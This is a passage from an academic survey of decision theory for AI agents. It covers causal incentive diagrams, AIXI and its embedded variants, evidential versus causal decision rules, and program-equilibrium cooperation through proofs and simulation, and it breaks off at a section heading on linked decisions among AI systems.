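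By this definition, a thermostat isn't an agent. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room got cold. The thermostat together with the engineers who designed it is an agent, because the engineers would have designed it differently if the heater cooled the room. The same holds for most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process would produce a different policy if actions had different effects, but the finished policy is frozen and generally doesn't adapt.

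Richens and Everitt's robustness theorems concern an agent that adjusts to a change without retraining, which few frozen policies can do for more than a limited range of changes. An incentive diagram mainly describes what the training process selects for. It can therefore apply to a deployed recommender that never infers that extreme users click more, as long as training kept whichever policies earned the most clicks.

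### Limits of the diagrams

Someone has to supply the graph, which Everitt and colleagues consider less of an obstacle here than in medicine because designers decide what a system observes and what it gets rewarded for. But the path through the user's opinions depends on human psychology, which designers don't choose. If they left out the arrow from posts to opinions, the diagram would show no incentive, and the analysis would not reveal the mistake. Kenton's experiments could reveal it. They are easy to run in a simulation, but with real users they would require changing how people respond to posts and then retraining the recommender.

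Richens and Everitt suggest extracting the causal graph from the agent, since a sufficiently robust agent must contain it. That could help with very capable systems, but it is less useful for a recommender that has only served one kind of user, because its policy may not encode the arrow in question.

Even with the right graph, the path criterion establishes only that an incentive is possible. If polarised users clicked no more than moderate ones, the path would still exist, but the recommender would gain nothing by using it. The diagram can't show how strong an incentive is or which of two is stronger, and it is poorly suited to causal relations that change over time. The criterion is most conclusive when there is no path, because then no parameter values can create the incentive.

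That answer concerns optimal policies, and a trained system's policy may not be optimal. Training could stop before the recommender learns that polarising readers increases clicks, or it could reward each post separately, so that later clicks never count in favour of an earlier post. A recommender trained to imitate human editors isn't maximising clicks, so a diagram with clicks as its utility would describe the wrong objective. The recommender would copy whatever the editors did to their readers' opinions, for reasons the diagram leaves out.

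## AIXI: how it treats its own actions and what it leaves out

AIXI doesn't need anyone to draw an incentive diagram, because it starts with every environment that a computer program could generate and eliminates those that don't fit what it observes. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) claims that this approach solves all the conceptual problems of intelligent action and that "only" computational problems remain. If he is right, AIXI should also solve the conceptual problem of using a hospital's files to choose a treatment.

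### The formula

AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action a, then receives an observation o and a numerical reward r. Its lifetime is m cycles, and in cycle k it chooses

aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ_{q: U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum represents AIXI's beliefs. U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each program q is a candidate environment that takes AIXI's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. The sum covers the programs whose output matches everything AIXI has observed so far and then continues with the future it is considering. Each program has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. This preference for short programs comes from Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction.

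The rest of the formula describes planning. The bracket adds up the rewards from now until the end of AIXI's life. Each Σ before it averages over what AIXI might observe next, and each max picks the best action at that point. The Σs and maxes alternate because AIXI will see each result before it acts again, so it plans a policy rather than a fixed sequence of actions. The programs are deterministic, but mixtures of them can represent chance.

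Suppose only two programs still fit AIXI's history. One is 10 bits long and rewards pressing the left of two buttons, and the other is 12 bits long and rewards pressing the right one. Their weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹², a ratio of four to one, so AIXI gives the left button an 80% chance of a reward and presses it if this is its last cycle. If it has more cycles and pressing the left button brings no reward, the 10-bit program no longer fits the history. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI's learning as this kind of elimination.

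### Actions as inputs

Pressing the left button did not change the four-to-one odds between the programs. Only the result could do that, because both programs accept any action and neither predicts which one will come. The same holds in an equivalent version of the theory, in which each environment ν gives probabilities. After some history, the weight of ν is proportional to

w_ν × ∏ᵢ ν(eᵢ | earlier history, aᵢ)

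where w_ν is its weight at the start and eᵢ is the percept in cycle i, meaning the observation and reward together. The product has a factor for each percept but none for the agent's actions. A joint distribution over the whole history would include a factor for the probability of each action, and removing such factors is exactly what the do-operator does. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, warn that an environment in this theory is not a joint distribution over actions and percepts, although the notation resembles a conditional probability.

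AIXI's own choice is therefore never evidence about which environment it is in, just as in the Bayesian control rule.

### Medical records that AIXI only observes

Suppose AIXI reads the file on the 2,000 HIV patients who had poor vitals after the first treatment, and must then decide whether to give the second treatment to new patients of the same kind. The following analysis applies AIXI's formula to this case and is original, not a published result.

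AIXI observes the doctors' choices and can learn from them, while its own choices are inputs. It therefore automatically makes the distinction that EDT's defenders drew between the agent's acts and the doctors'. But it also needs to know why the doctors treated some patients and not others. As before, if they used only the file, the treatment saves five patients in a hundred, but if they also noticed frailty, it kills five in a hundred. A program can generate the records either way and then respond to AIXI's treatments accordingly.

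Reading the file doesn't change the odds between the two programs, just as it didn't help the Bayesian agent that was unsure of the graph, so the odds depend only on the programs' lengths. The table shows what AIXI would do if these were the only two programs and it had no time to experiment.

| | "File only" program is 3 bits shorter | "Noticed frailty" program is 3 bits shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on "file only" | 89% | 11% |
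| Expected death rate with the treatment | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Expected death rate without it | 51.5% | 44.5% |
| AIXI's choice | Treat | Withhold |

The description lengths depend on which universal machine AIXI uses, but switching machines changes the length of the shortest description of anything by at most a constant. In ordinary prediction, this causes only a limited number of extra mistakes. Here, however, the file contains nothing that would correct a mistake, so a difference of a few bits can determine whether patients get the treatment.

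A preference for simplicity could even favour the wrong answer. Suppose AIXI sees the first set of drug records without the patients' illness. A program in which illness plays no part needs only three numbers: the share of patients treated and the two death rates, 41% and 20%. A program with a hidden illness needs seven. Many programs of the longer kind fit the records, so together they keep some weight, but the drug helps in some of them and is even more harmful than it looks in others. AIXI would probably favour the raw comparison and withhold a drug that saves lives, even though it treats its own action as an intervention.

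The best reply is that AIXI's history would contain much more than one file. If AIXI had also seen medical textbooks, or both records and trial results for many drugs, a program containing the rule "doctors treat sicker patients" could reuse that rule and might be the shortest program for the whole history. A human analyst would reason the same way. But the knowledge that settles the question would then come from those other sources, as it did for every other agent that had to justify a causal graph.

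AIXI can also experiment, and its choice of action determines how quickly it learns. Suppose it starts with odds of eight to one for the "file only" program, but the doctors actually noticed frailty. The two programs predict similar death rates for treated patients, 47.5% and 48.5%, so it would take about 10,000 treated patients, on average, to bring the odds to even. It would take only about 130 untreated patients, for whom the programs predict 52.5% and 43.5%. Withholding the treatment from 500 patients would usually show which program is right. AIXI would expect this to cause about 19 extra deaths, and to save about one life for every 200 later patients. It would therefore run the trial if it expected to decide for more than about 4,000 later patients. AIXI needs no special rule for exploring to make this trade-off, because the later maximisations in its formula already take into account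 what it will have learned.

The universal prior therefore gives AIXI an answer in every case and a principled way to plan experiments, but it does not identify an effect that the records don't determine. Solomonoff's theorem guarantees accurate predictions of the next observation, but both programs already predict the file equally well. Leike and Hutter state a similar limit for AIXI, which learns to predict the value of the actions it takes but generally not of those it doesn't. Hutter's claim that only computational problems remain is too strong for an agent that must act on records before it can experiment, because unlimited computing power could not distinguish the two programs.

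### How much the prior can matter

The choice of universal machine can have much larger effects than the few bits that made the difference in the hospital. Leike and Hutter prove that for any finite lifetime m, some universal machine makes AIXI indifferent between all policies. The machine uses the first m bits of each program as a key to scramble AIXI's actions before passing them on. Since AIXI gives equal weight to every key, it expects the same results whatever it does.

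Their "dogmatic prior" makes AIXI follow an arbitrary policy. Let the policy be "never give the drug", and let average reward range from 0 to 1. One environment behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture of environments as long as AIXI withholds the drug, but gives no reward after the first dose. Suppose this environment starts with ten times the weight of the usual mixture. The two are indistinguishable until AIXI gives the drug, so nothing it observes before then can change the odds. AIXI expects an average reward of at most 1/11 from giving the drug. As long as it expects more than that from withholding the drug, it will withhold it and never run the trial that would prove the environment wrong.

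For any policy, there is a universal prior under which AIXI with a finite lifetime would follow it. Leike and Hutter also prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. AIXI is still optimal in one sense. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) states, no agent achieves a higher expected reward, averaged over computable environments weighted by the universal prior. However, those weights depend on the universal Turing machine used to define the prior.

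The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say so of the first, which has no program of m bits or fewer. But nobody has found a satisfactory way to define a natural machine, so the theory can't simply exclude contrived ones. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves a version of the dogmatic result that also covers environment classes that don't contain the mixture itself. One remedy Leike and Hutter mention is to make AIXI explore more than is optimal under its prior, so that it eventually gives the drug.

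### What AIXI cannot represent

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI, which is outside its environment, to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating him. This picture is accurate for chess, as Everitt and colleagues note, but not for a machine made of the same matter as its surroundings.

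A program in AIXI's class can model a lesion that causes cancer, but not one that also influences AIXI's decision to smoke, because the program receives that decision as an input. AIXI would therefore smoke, as a CDT agent would, without being able to represent the smoking lesion problem.

Newcomb's predictor is harder to represent, because a program that predicted AIXI from its workings would have to compute what AIXI does. No program can do that exactly for AIXI in general, or contain an exact copy of AIXI. But a program can reproduce the predictor's results. Suppose AIXI faces the boxes many times and sees the contents only after choosing. The rule "pay a million when the action is to take one box" is short, and it would fit the results if the predictor were always right. AIXI could then learn to take one box by treating its choice as the cause of the million. If it faced the boxes only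 once, its decision would depend on how much weight its earlier experience had given to programs of this kind, compared with programs that fix the contents beforehand.

AIXI's own hardware is also part of the world. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its circuits and makes it misbehave. AIXI plans its actions but never predicts them, so it would keep returning to such a room, planning to behave properly each time. Wyeth and Hutter devised a variant that works out at every step what its past actions really were, so it can attribute the errors to the room.

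*Embedded Agency* adds that an agent inside its environment can only use a model small enough to fit inside that environment too. AIXI, by contrast, has more computing power than any environment it considers.

### Three rules for an agent inside its environment

Everitt and colleagues extended EDT and CDT to agents that make a sequence of decisions inside their environment. The hidden state s from their single-decision graph now influences every action and percept. The agent has an accurate model of all this, including the probability of each of its own actions. When it predicts the next percept, it can use one of three beliefs about s, where h is the history so far:

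Action-evidential: P(s | h, next action)

Policy-evidential: P(s | h, whole policy from now on)

Causal: P(s | h)

Causal decision theory has no separate rule for whole policies, because planned interventions give the agent no evidence about the hidden state. Past actions are part of the history h, so they count as evidence under all three rules. If a parasite makes people fond of cats, even a causal agent should think it more likely that it is infected after petting a kitten. AIXI would not, because it never treats its own actions as evidence, even after taking them.

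Everitt and colleagues programmed the three rules and compared their choices on five problems.

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take one box | Take one box | Take both |
| With a contract on offer | Refuse it, take one box | Refuse it, take one box | Sign it, take one box |
| With a chance to look first | Don't look, take one box | Don't look, take one box | Indifferent to looking, take both |
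| Kitten and parasite | Don't pet | Don't pet | Pet |
| Kitten, parasite and doctor | See the doctor, don't pet | Avoid the doctor, don't pet | See the doctor, pet |

Before the predictor makes its prediction, the agent can sign a contract that costs $300,000 and requires it to pay $2,000 if it takes both boxes. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an evidential agent expects $990,000 from taking one box and doesn't need the contract. Without the contract, a causal agent would take both boxes and expect $501,000, given even odds that the opaque box is full. Signing gives the causal agent a reason to take only the opaque box, which leads the predictor to fill it, so the agent ends up with $700,000 after paying for the contract.

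The two evidential rules differ only in the last problem. Half of all agents have the parasite and lose 10 points unless they give up 4 points to have a doctor remove it. Without the doctor, infected agents meet a kitten 20% of the time and pet it 80% of the time, while healthy agents always meet one and pet it 20% of the time. Under the action-evidential rule, staying away from the doctor has a value of −4.3 points, so the agent goes. Under the policy-evidential rule, the plan not to pet a kitten is evidence of health even before a kitten appears. This raises the value of staying away to −3.5, so the agent doesn't go.

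The second value depends on the model's requirement that the agent act at every step. An agent that meets no kitten must still choose between two meaningless actions, each with probability one half. Conditioning on a policy that specifies one of them halves the weight of the histories without a kitten, and in all of those the agent is infected. If we remove the meaningless choice, the same calculation gives −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent sees the doctor after all. The example still illustrates what it means to treat a plan as evidence, but the published result is not robust to this modeling detail.

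Everitt and colleagues also show that one can move uncertainty out of the hidden state and into chance without changing the probability of any action or percept. The advice of both evidential rules stays the same, but the causal rule's advice may change, and it matches the action-evidential rule's if there is only one possible hidden state. This recalls Shpitser's point that causal reasoning needs more than a joint distribution. Someone therefore has to decide what belongs in the hidden state, and in 2015 there was no general principle for doing so.

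### Approximations that a computer can run

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), Hutter calls uncomputability AIXI's major drawback. In 2009 he described its actions as limit-computable, meaning that a program could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but nobody could tell when it had settled. According to Wyeth and Hutter, later work showed that AIXI may be harder to compute than that unless one accepts approximately optimal actions.

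*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes the first version of AIXI that an ordinary computer can run. This version replaces the sum over all programs with a form of Context Tree Weighting, which averages over models in which the next symbol depends on a limited number of recent ones. It also replaces the full calculation of possible futures with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples some of them. The paper reports encouraging results on various tasks involving chance and hidden information, which shows that AIXI can guide the design of working programs.

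The approximation is computable because it considers far fewer environments, so AIXI's optimality across all computable environments no longer applies. It would also do no better than AIXI with the HIV records, for the same reason.

### Letting the programs generate the actions

The most direct way to put AIXI inside its environment is to have each program generate the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. A program's weight now depends on the probability it assigns to the agent's actions, so an action is evidence about the environment, as in the action-evidential rule. Such a program can also represent a lesion that influences the agent's choices.

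But joint AIXI may learn less reliably. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment whose reward always equals the action just taken, 0 or 1. Ordinary AIXI's predictions would soon become accurate there, but they prove that for some sequences of actions, the joint predictor never permanently settles on the right reward. Such sequences are incomputable, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would produce one. But its own actions are also incomputable, so no program in its class generates its true history, and the usual guarantees of learning don't apply. Rescaling the predictor's probabilities to sum to 1 restores learning in deterministic environments, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this works in stochastic ones.

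### Reflective oracles

To predict itself, an agent has to belong to the class of things it can predict. A simple paradox seems to rule this out. If a program queries a perfect predictor about whether the program will output 1, and then does the opposite of what was predicted, any definite answer is wrong.

A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", where the program may itself consult the oracle. It avoids the contradiction because it may answer at random when that probability is exactly p. If the contrary program asks about p = ½, the oracle says yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½.

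Benya Fallenstein and colleagues used this device in 2015 to build a version of AIXI that is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so those environments can contain other agents of the same kind. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) applied it to the old game theory problem of finding beliefs for each player that give some probability to what the others will actually do when all of them reason optimally. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives more rigorous proofs and allows agents to have any finite number of actions. It also covers games whose rules the players don't know, using agents that choose by Thompson sampling.

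Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a program can approximate reflective AIXI with guesses that improve the longer it runs. Wyeth and Hutter note that this is a better result than anyone has proved for AIXI itself. But the program might take impractically long to produce a useful guess. In the theory, the agent also still has unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter consider this a serious limitation because it leaves unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself.

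*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) addresses the learning failure by examining whether a universal predictor can match a strategy that predicts only part of a sequence, such as the percepts but not the actions. The paper obtains guarantees of this kind for both deterministic and random data, using a reflective oracle. An agent could thus learn how its environment responds without modelling its own behaviour well, but this applies only to the responses it actually observes.

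### Agents that predict their own actions

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. It has one set of beliefs about its environment and another about its own policy. At each step it chooses the action that would lead to the most reward if it then behaved as it predicts. The two sets of beliefs start out independent, so its choice of action gives it no direct evidence about the environment, as in AIXI.

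Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI would eventually act optimally, but Wyeth found gaps in the proof, including an assumption that nearly amounts to the conclusion. To show how the assumption can fail, he describes an agent that can swim well and wants to get from one island to another. After jumping into the water, it could swim or let itself drown. If it doesn't trust itself to swim, it never jumps and never finds out that it would have swum. AIXI would plan to jump and then swim, but its confidence in its plans also sends the robot back into the radioactive room.

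Wyeth's own proposal uses a reflective oracle and a single set of beliefs about actions and percepts together. He shows that, with such an oracle, these joint beliefs differ from Self-AIXI's separate beliefs only by a constant factor. An agent that starts with either kind of belief can learn that the other kind describes its situation better. He also tried to prove that the agent acts almost optimally if it trusts itself enough, but later marked the theorem as broken.

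*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) repairs the Self-AIXI result by adding random exploration. With a small probability τ, the agent picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the one that looks best. It then comes close to optimal behaviour in the long run without the doubtful assumption. The random actions act as a small randomised trial throughout the agent's life, so its records always contain some actions that no hidden cause selected. The drawback is that some of these actions will be bad. With two available actions and τ at 10%, the agent would take the one that looks worse 5% of the time, even if that action were fatal.

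### Embedded universal agents

The most ambitious of these theories is *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), from a group at Google that includes Hutter. It describes agents with beliefs about whole "universes", each containing the agent and everything around it. The agents predict their own actions along with their percepts, and initially give more weight to simpler universes. A reflective oracle ensures that the true universe is among those they consider. Meulemans and colleagues prove that when such agents interact, they come to act almost optimally given their beliefs about themselves and one another.

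These agents reason like EDT agents. Two similar agents take less code to describe together than two unrelated ones, so an agent that favours simpler universes treats its own behaviour as evidence about what others do. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this link is always present at the start. An agent facing its twin in a prisoner's dilemma can therefore cooperate because it expects the twin to choose as it does. AIXI could not represent this link. The idealised agent depends on a reflective oracle, which no program can compute exactly, and on a sum over infinitely many universes.

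Meulemans and colleagues suggest that their theory is a natural way to describe current AI systems built on models that predict both actions and percepts. The imitation models that treated their own choices as an expert's also predicted both. The theory's guarantee requires the true universe, including the agent itself, to be among the hypotheses. A model trained only on recordings of informed experts has learned to predict a different agent, so it doesn't meet this condition when it starts to act.

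The same preference for shared code could cause trouble in the hospital, though Meulemans and colleagues do not draw this inference. A universe in which one rule generates both the doctors' and the agent's decisions to treat may be simpler than one with two separate rules. If the doctors treated frail patients more often, an agent that gave this universe much weight would take its own decision to treat a patient as evidence that the patient was frail, and so would again use the wrong reference class. The agent could correct the mistake by treating some patients and seeing that they were no frailer than the rest, but not by reading more of the doctors' files.

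## Agents that can read each other's source code

The embedded agents in the last section could cooperate with a twin because each treated its own choice as evidence about the twin's. Programs that can read each other's code can link their choices more directly. Theorists usually study this in a prisoner's dilemma that two programs play once. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the other program does, so standard game theory predicts that both will defect.

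### Cooperating with an exact copy

In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. The two programs are in program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz's example is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1. J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee had described programs of this kind in the 1980s.

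Matching texts can support many other outcomes. Suppose both players submit a program under which, if the texts match, player 2 always cooperates and player 1 cooperates 60% of the time. Player 1 then averages 2.4 and player 2 only 1.2, but player 2 would get at most 1 by submitting a different program. Tennenholtz proves that such programs can support any payoffs the players could get by acting independently, as long as each player gets at least as much as the others could limit them to. Mutual defection also remains possible. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states the general result that programs that ignore their opponents and play an ordinary equilibrium are also in program equilibrium.

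Comparing texts is fragile. If one player adds a comment to the code or writes the same program in another language, the texts no longer match and both programs defect.

### Cooperating on the basis of a proof

A less fragile program would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. It could run that code to find out, but if both programs did this, neither would ever finish. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses proofs instead. Its program FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, using the standard axioms of arithmetic, which are strong enough to prove statements about what programs output. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and otherwise defects. As long as everything the axioms prove is true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

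Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though they may seem stuck because each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will. Critch (2016) reports in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, when asked what happens, all either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument for the right answer.

The proof uses a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Write □P for "P has a proof". Löb's theorem says that if the axioms prove □P → P, they also prove P. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The argument then has five steps:

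1. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does, so □A → B and □B → A.
2. Together, these give (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each part, so □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 give □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. The axioms can prove step 4, so by Löb's theorem they prove "A and B".

Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence. Suppose the axioms prove □P → P. A standard construction provides a sentence S that is provably equivalent to □S → P. If S has a proof, then so do □S → P and □S, which together give a proof of P. The axioms prove this implication, □S → □P, and combining it with □P → P gives □S → P. That is equivalent to S, so S is provable. Therefore □S is provable, and so is P.

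The wording of FairBot's condition matters. Two programs that each cooperate unless they can prove that the other will defect end up defecting against each other, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. The proof uses the same five steps, with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

FairBot also cooperates with programs that would cooperate no matter what it did. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste and designed PrudentBot to avoid it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. For the second proof, it may assume that arithmetic is consistent. Without this assumption, it could not prove that FairBot, for example, defects against such a program. FairBot defects only when there is no proof that the program cooperates, and the ordinary axioms are not enough to prove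 that no such proof exists. The table gives each program's payoff against four opponents.

| | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text comparison | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Barasz and colleagues justify exploiting unconditional cooperators by comparing them to a cold virus. The virus could mutate and make its host much sicker, but it doesn't, and nobody thinks the host should infect friends in return. They don't claim that PrudentBot is the best possible program. No program does best against every opponent, because for any program someone can write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all others.

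### Limited proofs and simulations

FairBot as described can't run on a real computer, because it may have to search infinitely many proofs. Critch limits the search to proofs of at most k characters and proves a version of Löb's theorem for limited proofs. If k is large enough, two limited FairBots cooperate. The result also covers programs with different texts and different limits, provided that each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and allows longer proofs for longer opponents. The result guarantees that a large enough k exists, but searching all proofs up to that length may still be impractical. Barasz and colleagues mention "intractably long computations" and the perfectly reliable exchange of source code as artificial features of their setup.

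When the opponent is a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, therefore prefer simulation, which only requires running the opponent. In 2019, Oesterheld found a way to make the simulations end. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one program cooperates outright and all the programs above it copy that choice. If ε is 5%, the chain averages 20 programs.

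An opponent that always defects then gets 3 in 5% of games and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.1, so it would do better by cooperating and getting 2. But Oesterheld's program gets 0 against this opponent in the 5% of games in which it cooperates outright, whereas FairBot never gets 0.

With three players, each program has two opponents to simulate, so each run starts an average of 1.9 new runs, and the simulations may multiply forever. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to determine which round of an imaginary repeated game it is in. It then simulates the earlier rounds by giving the other programs a shortened sequence, so the simulations always reach a first round in which no program simulates another. Cooper and colleagues also prove that without shared random numbers, simulation cannot achieve every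 outcome that Tennenholtz's text comparison can.

### Setting the act, the policy or the algorithm

Critch uses FairBot to argue against CDT. Suppose two FairBots run on computers in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment, so neither answer affects the other. An intervention that changed one answer to "defect" would leave the other unchanged and raise that program's payoff from 2 to 3. But no program can get 3 against FairBot, because FairBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates.

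The player who submits a program doesn't have this problem. The program's text causally affects what the opponent does, so even a player who follows CDT and expects to face FairBot would submit FairBot rather than a program that always defects. CDT recommends defecting here only when it is applied to the program's output after the program is fixed.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, represent both levels of choice in one graph. Like Kenton and colleagues, they give each variable a second node for the rule that determines it. The agent's decision rule is therefore separate from its decision. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor studies the rule, which influences both the decision and the prediction:

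decision ← decision rule → prediction → payoff

The decision also has its own arrow to the payoff. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time.

EDT conditions on the decision, which is evidence about the rule and therefore about the prediction. The agent expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, so it takes one. CDT sets the decision, which removes the arrow from the rule to the decision. The prediction then doesn't depend on the choice, so the agent takes both boxes. A policy-level theory sets the decision rule instead. The rule causally affects the prediction, so the agent gets the same two figures as under EDT and also takes one box.

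The causal agent of Everitt, Leike and Hutter behaves the same whether it chooses a whole policy or one action at a time, because their graph has no separate node for the agent's policy.

Functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, sets the output of the agent's algorithm wherever that algorithm runs, rather than setting only the agent's own rule. This changes the agent's choice when it plays the prisoner's dilemma against a twin with the same source code. In an ordinary causal graph, the source code is a common cause of both decision rules. Changing the agent's rule leaves the twin's unchanged, so a policy-level version of causal decision theory (CDT) defects. FDT uses a "logical" graph with an arrow from the agent's rule to the twin's, so it cooperates.

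MacDermott and colleagues also consider a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the second box if it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing the million. EDT and CDT agents take both boxes, as they did in the earlier case after looking inside. They average $11,000, because the predictor seldom gives them the million. If they could commit in advance to leaving the $1,000 whenever they saw the million, they would average $990,010. Agents that use policy-level theories act as if they had made that commitment, because they choose a rule without taking into account what they have seen. MacDermott and colleagues call this "updatelessness".

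| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT: condition on the act | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| CDT: set the act | Both | Both | Defect |
| Policy-level EDT: condition on the rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Policy-level CDT: set the agent's own rule | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT: set the rule wherever it runs | One box | One box | Cooperate |

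Policy-level EDT also avoids the mistake of the agent who paid $10,000 for good news about a ship, because the agent's rule gives no evidence about whether the ship has sunk. MacDermott and colleagues think policy-level EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. The two theories seem to disagree only on cases such as the smoking lesion, which some philosophers consider poorly defined.

### If a fixed program gave another output

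The theories need different kinds of data. According to MacDermott and colleagues, an EDT agent can observe similar agents facing the same choice and record what happens to them. Deciding which agents are similar enough can be hard, as the HIV problem showed. A CDT agent needs a trial in which someone assigns actions at random and the predictor can't foresee the assignment. Policy-level CDT needs a similar trial that assigns decision rules. For FDT, nobody has been able to describe a suitable experiment even in principle, because it would have to change what a given algorithm outputs everywhere at once.

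Part of the problem is logical, because a fixed program's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If a program provably outputs "cooperate", then supposing that it outputs "defect" leads to a contradiction, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction.

This can mislead an agent that chooses by proof. Suppose a program can take $5 or $10. It takes the $5 if it can prove the statement "if I take $5 I get $5, and if I take $10 I get nothing", and otherwise takes the $10. If the statement had a proof, the program would take the $5. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because in ordinary logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. So if the statement has a proof, it is true. The axioms prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem they also prove the statement. The program therefore takes the $5 instead of the $10, because of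 the same theorem that lets two FairBots cooperate. The "chicken rule" mentioned earlier prevents this by making the program take the $10 if it can prove that it won't. But the rule doesn't explain what it means for a fixed program to give a different output.

FDT also needs a way to tell which programs run the same algorithm. If only programs with identical source code count as the same, FDT is as fragile as Tennenholtz's program. If any two programs that give the same output count as the same, FairBot would count as the same algorithm as a program that always cooperates, at least when both face a cooperator. A useful definition has to fall somewhere in between.

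Others object to what FDT recommends. Suppose the smaller transparent box contains $980,000 instead of $1,000. An agent that sees the million could take both boxes and leave with $1,980,000. FDT recommends leaving the $980,000 behind, because the rule of taking one box averages $999,800, while the rule of taking both averages $990,000. A defender of FDT can reply that agents who would take both boxes seldom see the million. A causal theorist considers the average irrelevant because this agent has already seen it.

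Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that participants in such disputes often claim that one theory outperforms another without defining performance. The paper's own measure is the average payoff that would result if a policy-maker could give everyone the same decision theory, for instance through education. For Newcomb's problem, let Δ be how much more likely the predictor would be to expect both boxes if everyone followed CDT than if everyone followed EDT. Assuming that agents have correct beliefs and that EDT agents take one box, CDT does better if

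Δ < (smaller sum) / (larger sum)

With the usual sums, this means that Δ must be less than 0.1 percentage points.

A predictor that used only people's age, sex and education might have an excellent record and still fail to detect that everyone had changed their decision theory. Δ would then be zero, and CDT would leave everyone $1,000 richer than EDT. If the predictor could read brain activity or source code, Δ might be close to 1, and EDT would do far better. The predictor's record can't distinguish these cases, so, as with the doctors in the HIV problem, one has to know what the predictor was responding to. Sjölander also proves that, if the predictor responds the same way to any two theories that recommend the same choice, all theories that recommend one box to everyone do equally well, so FDT would do as well as EDT. Developers of an AI system are in much the same position as this policy-maker.

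Shpitser wanted to extend CDT because of cases like these. He called it a fairly reasonable theory for a world without "counterfactually linked decisions", such as those of an agent and its twin. In his view, ordinary interventions cannot express that setting one decision also sets another, just as probability theory cannot express confounding. He thought that timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, essentially extended CDT in the way he wanted.

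The logical graphs that MacDermott and colleagues describe are an extension of this kind, since they keep the do-operator and add arrows for logical dependence. But the objection to EDT also applies to them, because the added arrows represent information that is missing from the records and that no experiment can yet supply.

### Linked decisions among AI systems

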